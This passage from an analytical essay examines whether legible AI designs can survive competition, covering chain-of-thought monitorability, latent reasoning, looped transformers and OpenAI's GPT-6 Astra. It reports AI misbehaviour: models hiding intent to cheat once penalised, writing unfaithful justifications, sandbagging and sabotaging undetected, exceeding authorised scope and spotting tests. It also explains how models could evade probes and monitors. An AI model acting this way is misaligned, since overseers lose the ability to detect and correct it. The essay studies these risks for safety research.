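Here k₀ is the multiple today, and C is the ordinary model's compute relative to today's. If a and b are equal, k stays constant. If the interpretable design improves more slowly, b is smaller than a and k keeps growing.

One hypothetical design needs only 10 times the compute of ordinary models today but improves more slowly than they do (a/b = 1.25). Its delay starts at 1.4 years and grows by three months every year. A second hypothetical design needs 100 times the compute but improves faster than ordinary models (a/b = 0.8). Its delay starts at 2.9 years and shrinks by about two and a half months every year. After ten years, the first design is 3.9 years behind and the second only 0.9, so someone comparing them today would probably pick the wrong one.

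If premise 3 is right, interpretable designs should behave like the first of these. The published results don't settle this. The original CRATE barely improved with size, which fits the premise. CRATE-α improved by 1.9 percentage points from its base size to its large one, when it also trained on more data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported about 85.2% for a large vision transformer with similar training, so the gap between the two designs shrank from 0.8 points to almost nothing. But CRATE-α used smaller patches, which take more compute, and followed a looser version of the constraint. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

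OpenAI's results are mixed. When Gao and colleagues made a sparse model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. This is the most hopeful result for legible networks. However, training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they didn't report how k changes with scale.

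A better experiment would copy Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's method for studying symmetry. Researchers would train an interpretable design and an ordinary one at four or five budgets, each about ten times the last, tune both equally well, and estimate a and b. They would also have to hold legibility constant, for instance by requiring that people predict new mistakes as accurately in the largest model as in the smallest. Otherwise a design could appear to scale well while gradually becoming opaque.

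### How much of the cost could disappear?

Developers have spent nearly a decade tuning ordinary transformers, while a few people have worked on the alternatives for a year or two. Gao and colleagues say that their training method leaves many neurons inactive and could be improved considerably. CRATE's rise from 70.8% to 83.2%, though partly due to other changes, also suggests that early measurements can greatly overstate how much performance a new design loses.

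Hardware is another reason to distrust the present figures, and sparse models are an extreme example of Hooker's argument that chips can determine which methods succeed. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. The fast circuits work on whole blocks of numbers, so when nearly every weight is zero, most of their multiplications are by zero. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a program that skipped the zeros would do a thousandth of the multiplications at about a sixteenth of the speed. In theory, it would finish about 60 times faster than the dense computation.

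In practice the saving would be smaller. Training still requires some calculations on the full grids to decide which weights to keep, and fetching scattered numbers from memory takes time. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could never match the efficiency of dense ones, because it would need extra space for wiring between arbitrary points. Better software and hardware could make sparse models much more efficient, but part of their disadvantage seems to be permanent.

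The disadvantage could be permanent without growing. If better engineering reduced k from 1,000 to 10 and k then stayed at 10, sparse models would remain about a year and a half behind.

### Using interpretability tools during training

A developer could instead keep an ordinary network and use post hoc interpretability to influence what it learns. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research and tools, calls this "intentional design". Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants to examine what the model would learn from each example and let it learn only part of that.

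Goodfire's example is a text of someone solving arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. With a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire can estimate which features a training step would strengthen, and the features' labels identify which relate to arithmetic and which to pirate speech. The aim is to keep the arithmetic features and discard the pirate speech features.

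Goodfire says that deleting the pirate part of each update fails because training on the examples still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. The company says it has methods that avoid this problem, but so far they work mainly on fairly simple behaviours.

The same problem makes it risky to use a probe as a training signal. For example, a probe might detect when a language model is making something up by reading one direction in its activations, and training might penalise high readings. The reading can fall because the model makes fewer things up, or because it represents the same behaviour in a different direction, which the probe doesn't read. Both changes reduce the penalty equally. If training produces the second change first, the model will still make things up, but the probe will no longer detect it.

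Goodfire's solution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, and the probe monitors the copy's internal numbers as the copy reads it. Since training can't change the copy, the model has to write something different to avoid the penalty and can't just rearrange its representations. Goodfire reports that this reduced false statements and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. To the company's surprise, the probe also still worked on the newly trained model.

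That is encouraging, but a frozen copy doesn't eliminate the risk. The model could learn to phrase false statements so that the copy fails to detect them. A more capable model would presumably have more ways to do this, while the copy stays the same. The evidence also comes from a company with a commercial interest in the method, and it covers only one kind of behaviour.

Developers also want to use interpretability tools to check finished models, which raises a further objection. If a model was trained to satisfy those tools, a good result may show only that it learned to satisfy them. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little computation during training and keeping different, more demanding ones for the final check. It acknowledges that this is untested, and that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that evades one of them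 might evade the others.

Goodfire argues that its approach is "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it adds computation to training instead of writing human rules into the network. This is partly right, since the method doesn't restrict the design and should need far less than 100 times the compute. But it avoids these burdens because the network it trains is still opaque. If the method works, developers will have more control over what the model learns, and they will depend even more on the accuracy of the tools they use to interpret it.

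## What developers choose under competition

A legible design that needs more compute could still succeed if developers wanted it enough to provide the extra compute. Premise 4 is that they won't do so as long as they have rivals. Until recently nobody could test this on the most capable systems, because no readable alternative was nearly as capable. In 2024 the leading laboratories adopted written reasoning, which lets people read some of a language model's intermediate steps. In September 2026 one of those laboratories released a model that does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

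### The argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, made a detailed case for premise 4 in 2023. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones or on their rivals', and abandon those that do badly.

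Competition can spread a trait that nobody wants. If one company rejects the most effective system because it is hard to control, a rival will use it and take the customers. Armies face the same pressure. After enough rounds of competition, the effective systems remain, whatever their other traits. Hendrycks expects those traits to include deception and self-preservation.

Hendrycks treats the history of AI as early evidence. Symbolic programs such as Deep Blue had explicit rules and separate parts that people could inspect. Researchers then moved to hand-designed features, later to features that networks learned themselves, and finally to networks that learn without human supervision. Hendrycks thinks people voluntarily gave up some oversight at each step because they were competing to build the most impressive systems.

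Sutton is right about the overall direction, though some of the speech and vision systems that lost were already hard to read. Computer chess fits his account best. Stockfish's developers deleted their readable evaluation function within three years of finding a stronger one. But chess tournaments reward only results, and a company's customers may care about other things too.

### Breeders and buyers

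In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but when people do the selecting, they get the traits they want. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions and has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because owners usually kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. AI systems are so far domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which ones to copy, sell or drop.

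Markets can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on it, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about nuclear power, where safety standards have risen for decades, but they mention that some analysts think those standards have become excessive and have held the industry back. If those analysts are right, when buyers and regulators insist on a safer product, it may lose ground to alternatives that face weaker rules.

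Domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that wants lethal AI will select for it.

This is a good reply to Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI, but it gives less hope for legible AI. Boudry and Friederich concede that deep learning systems are opaque to their engineers, but answer that breeders could choose the calmest puppies without knowing how inheritance worked. If buyers can get well-behaved AI in the same way, by keeping the models that do well in tests, they don't need to know how the models work.

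Airline passengers wanted aeroplanes that didn't crash and never asked to understand them, but engineers had to understand aircraft to make them safe. Competition may likewise favour legibility in AI indirectly, if developers can't make models reliable enough without understanding them.

### Selection for capability and selection of opacity

The philosopher Elliott Sober described a children's toy in which balls of several sizes drop through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects the green balls for their size, not their color. If the small balls were red, red balls would reach the bottom instead.

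Developers who adopt opaque models mostly select them for capability, and opacity comes along as a by-product. An equation by George Price, which Hendrycks cites, makes this precise. Let z be 1 for a legible design and 0 for an opaque one, and let w be the number of copies that a design leaves in the next round. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / (average w)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if legible designs tend to leave fewer copies than opaque ones. Suppose a market has two legible designs that leave one copy each and two more capable opaque designs that leave three each. Two of the next eight designs are then legible, so the legible share falls from 50% to 25%, which matches the equation (−0.5 / 2 = −0.25). If instead one legible and one opaque design are capable enough to leave three copies each, and the other two leave one each, developers select for capability just as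 strongly, but the covariance is zero and the legible share stays at 50%.

Competition therefore removes legible designs only while they are less capable. It would spread them if legibility came with an advantage.

A developer can also have a reason to want opacity itself. Rivals can distil a better model by training a cheaper one on its outputs, and written reasoning is especially useful for this. Kahn (2026) notes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that a model which keeps part of its reasoning out of the text is harder to distil. But a company can get most of this protection by keeping the written reasoning secret from customers, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model, and its own engineers can still read all of it.

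### Why written reasoning won

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in a large model. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that, the model can't finish it in one pass. Written reasoning lets it write down an intermediate result, read it back in at the first layer and continue.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the text is necessary. When a transformer works on a new token, it can look back at its internal numbers for earlier tokens. But information only moves from lower layers to higher ones, so the model can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down. If a problem needs 1,000 layers of processing in sequence, a model with 100 layers must make ten passes and write something at least nine times between them.

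Models that wrote out their reasoning scored much higher on mathematics problems. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google added a few worked solutions to the prompt of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, so that it would write out its own steps. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a selective American mathematics contest, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. Other leading developers soon trained models in the same way.

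Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls the adoption of written reasoning "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety. Developers selected for capability, in Sober's sense, and got a method that people could partly read. This counts against any version of the argument in which more capable methods are always less legible.

Language models write readable English because they learned from human writing, not because anyone designed the text to be clear. The calculation that produces each token is as opaque as ever. The readable text therefore doesn't help the case for designs that developers choose for their transparency.

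At least one developer has also given up a little performance for readability. In its January 2025 report on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote that an early version of the model mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance, and kept it because people found the result easier to read.

### How much the text reveals

People can read a model's written reasoning, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often on new questions, and justified those answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. The same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short, or inserted mistakes into it, to see whether the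 answer changed. How often it changed varied by task, from hardly ever to usually. On most of the tasks they studied, larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In April 2025, Anthropic repeated the experiment with models that did, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

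Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test were faithful by other measures. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates how often the text misleads, but researchers have not agreed on a measure to replace it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility and coverage, two properties that are simpler than faithfulness. A text is legible if a person can follow it, and it has coverage if it contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. Another language model can do the scoring cheaply. But a text can have both properties and still describe the wrong process. For example, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was clear and complete,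 but it didn't describe the method Claude had used.

Reading what a model writes before it acts often helps developers catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so, and that monitors which read such text can catch more misbehaviour than monitors which see only the model's actions.

A more recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite result. GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of a simulation for violations by GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many records this involved or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots, so a different monitor might have done better. The result at least shows that a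 plausible explanation can mislead an overseer.

### The 2025 warning

Korbak and 40 colleagues, including Hendrycks and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came from most of the leading laboratories and several independent institutes. They gave two reasons why a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory, so some of the relevant reasoning has to appear there. On easier tasks, the model only tends to write its reasoning down, and that tendency could disappear.

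"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes four ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so with enough of it the written reasoning could drift from ordinary English into whatever shorthand works best. Developers might also reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, which teaches the model to change what it writes without changing how it thinks. Even if they reward only the answer, the same weights produce both answer and reasoning, so training on one can also change the other. Finally, a new architecture might let the model reason at length without writing.

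In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop mentioning the intention but went on cheating. A developer can avoid this by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that set the reward. However, training on the final answers can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both, and the developer could still switch to an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read.

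"Chain of Thought Monitorability" (2025) recommends that developers measure how well written reasoning supports monitoring, publish the results and weigh them in decisions. Developers would not have to preserve written reasoning regardless of the drawbacks, but the paper recommends that those considering an architecture without readable reasoning think about whether to proceed, and explain the decision if they release the model.

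### What latent reasoning gains and loses

In latent reasoning, a model passes on intermediate results as internal numbers instead of words. These numbers can carry far more information than text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a representation made of 8,000 16-bit numbers can hold 128,000 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. Much of that capacity is probably redundant, but the difference is a good reason to expect some gain from leaving the words out.

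In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to feed its final internal numbers back in as the next input. They compared it with versions that wrote out their steps or answered immediately.

| Task | Answers at once | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

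Latent reasoning was worse than written reasoning at mathematics but much better at the puzzles, where the solver has to find a route through a network of invented facts. Hao and colleagues think the internal numbers can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a sentence commits the model to one. Latent reasoning also needed about a third as many steps on both tasks.

A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, runs the same layers more than once before producing each token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a token goes through layers 1, 2 and 3 of a four-layer model, returns twice from layer 3 to layer 2, and then moves on to layer 4. The token gets eight layers of processing from a model that stores only four. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and found that extra loops improved its results on reasoning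 tests, up to about the compute that a 50-billion-parameter model would use.

Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. If that held for the largest models, a developer that refused to use them would need 2 to 10 times as much compute to match rivals that did. It would be five months to 1.4 years behind, by the earlier delay calculation.

Loops don't always help, though. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes repeating middle layers in two finished models without retraining them. None of the dozens of settings tried raised accuracy on a broad knowledge test by more than chance could explain. The method's inventors had reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points for a small model, but at most 1.1 for a larger one. This is weak evidence about models that learn to use loops during training, but it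 suggests that adding loops doesn't automatically improve a model.

Developers can't yet fully replace written reasoning. Models learn to reason in words partly by reading human reasoning, and people have written no such examples in a network's internal numbers. Models that feed their thoughts back in are also slower to train, because they have to finish each thought before starting the next, while an ordinary model can process every word of a known passage at once. Each pass through this loop uses compute, so on a fixed budget, more loops leave less for writing. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a few loops rather than a thousand.

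### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which uses some recurrent depth, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated the same day that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

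OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. It also stressed that Astra had mostly shown evasion when asked to, and that it behaved better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of that improvement could come from Astra revealing less.

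In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a test in which researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of long reasoning texts. OpenAI called the result encouraging, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it.

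Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the other model solved 20% of such tasks, for example, Astra would solve about 68%. A model doesn't need to reveal its reasoning on tasks it can do without writing.

Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, said that the architecture might be the worst development for AI safety to date if early reports about it were true (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki answered that OpenAI had limited the loops so that the reasoning stayed legible, and that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

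The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat persuasive. Developers have added layers for years, and a model with 200 ordinary layers can do as much between tokens as one that runs 100 layers twice. In the example of a problem that needs 1,000 layers, either model would still have to write something at least four times. But a 100-layer model that runs its layers only once per token would have to write at least nine times, so doubling the depth removes more than half of the places where an overseer could look.

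Pachocki also said that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and his laboratory has since found evidence for this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that predicted ordinary text better also reasoned better without writing. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

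The finding on reinforcement learning differs from the one in March, when The Decoder reported that reinforcement learning reduced control by more than a factor of ten. Both results could be right, since the effect may depend on what the training rewards. But by November developers seemed to have much less reason than in March to hope that more training would keep the reasoning honest.

Legibility can fall without anyone choosing opacity if better prediction alone lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning. Capability and legibility rose together in 2024 because models needed text to solve hard problems. As models improve, they need text for fewer problems, and the covariance in Price's equation could turn negative again.

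### Why one company's restraint may not last

Several critics worried more about what rivals would do next than about Astra. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI developments, told Pachocki that others might go further with such architectures even if OpenAI didn't.

In a made-up example, two companies each value readable reasoning at $3 billion because it helps them find faults. If only one switches to latent reasoning, it takes $10 billion of sales from the other, but if both switch, sales don't change. A company therefore gains $7 billion by switching when its rival doesn't. When its rival does switch, it loses $3 billion if it follows and $10 billion if it doesn't. Each company does better by switching whatever the other does, so both switch, and each ends up $3 billion worse off than if neither had.

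Both companies in this example want legibility, but competition still leads them to give it up, which is the strongest form of premise 4. An enforceable agreement would prevent this and leave both better off, and Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical terms. Such a standard could limit depth per token, which an auditor could check. The November findings suggest that this limit wouldn't be enough, because better training also reduces how much a model needs to write.

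Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 warning, had been pressing for such commitments inside OpenAI. The company dismissed them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In a joint letter, the three said that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not make changes that reduce it further. Understanding AI reports that Korbak believes he lost his job for raising these concerns, while OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to speaking out. As long as the facts are disputed, the episode is weak evidence of how much OpenAI values legibility.

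### What else developers gain from legibility

Developers have selfish reasons to keep their models' reasoning readable. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the agents' written reasoning. Engineers also routinely read a model's reasoning to find out whether it failed a test because it lacked the ability, because the test software had a bug or because it had memorised the wrong answer. Without that reasoning, they have to find such faults by trial and error.

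OpenAI also spends money on oversight. It now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. A company that cared only about capability wouldn't do this. But OpenAI is paying to monitor an opaque model, and it would need to spend less if the model were easier to follow.

Customers don't choose on capability alone. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) called Astra the best model so far, especially for graphics. But in *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. These are two individual opinions, and neither is based on whether anyone can understand how the models work.

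Customers in finance and safety-critical work have a stronger interest in legibility, as Amodei pointed out. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is one reason simple credit models have survived. However, a lender can also use an opaque model and compute the reasons afterwards, with the risks that Rudin described. Customers who can check an answer directly, as mathematicians can with machine-checked proofs, have less need to understand the system that produced it.

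The lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) go further in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* points out that being able to observe a model's behaviour is already critical under some regulatory regimes.

### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act will require developers who sell high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

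The duties require developers to offer more than capability to sell in Europe, but lawmakers postponed them. Until the duties apply, a developer gains little in Europe by having an interpretable system ready early, and a rival can spend the same time and money on performance.

The duties concern whether the user can interpret the output and use it properly, so they won't require a legible architecture even when they apply. A developer could probably comply by providing an opaque network with clear instructions, accuracy figures and some post hoc explanation. An additive model would make compliance easier for a lender, but the law doesn't require one.

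### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a flagship model is expensive for a company with close rivals, so this is good evidence against a crude version of premise 4, that developers always release their most capable model.

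The delay was short. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Public reports don't explain how it differs from the shelved model, and nothing in them suggests that OpenAI changed the architecture to make it easier to follow.

OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour. Less than a month earlier, it had released GPT-6 Astra despite finding that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. It disclosed the loss and added more monitoring. OpenAI was willing to accept a model that was harder to understand as long as it did well in tests, but not one that disobeyed its limits, at least until it had a better one. Those tests will become less informative if models get better at recognising them. OpenAI learned in November how often its models suspected they were being tested, because the models wrote their suspicions down. According to Exame, they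 did so in 57% to 84% of attempts at one evaluation, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 24% of the sessions examined from real programming work.
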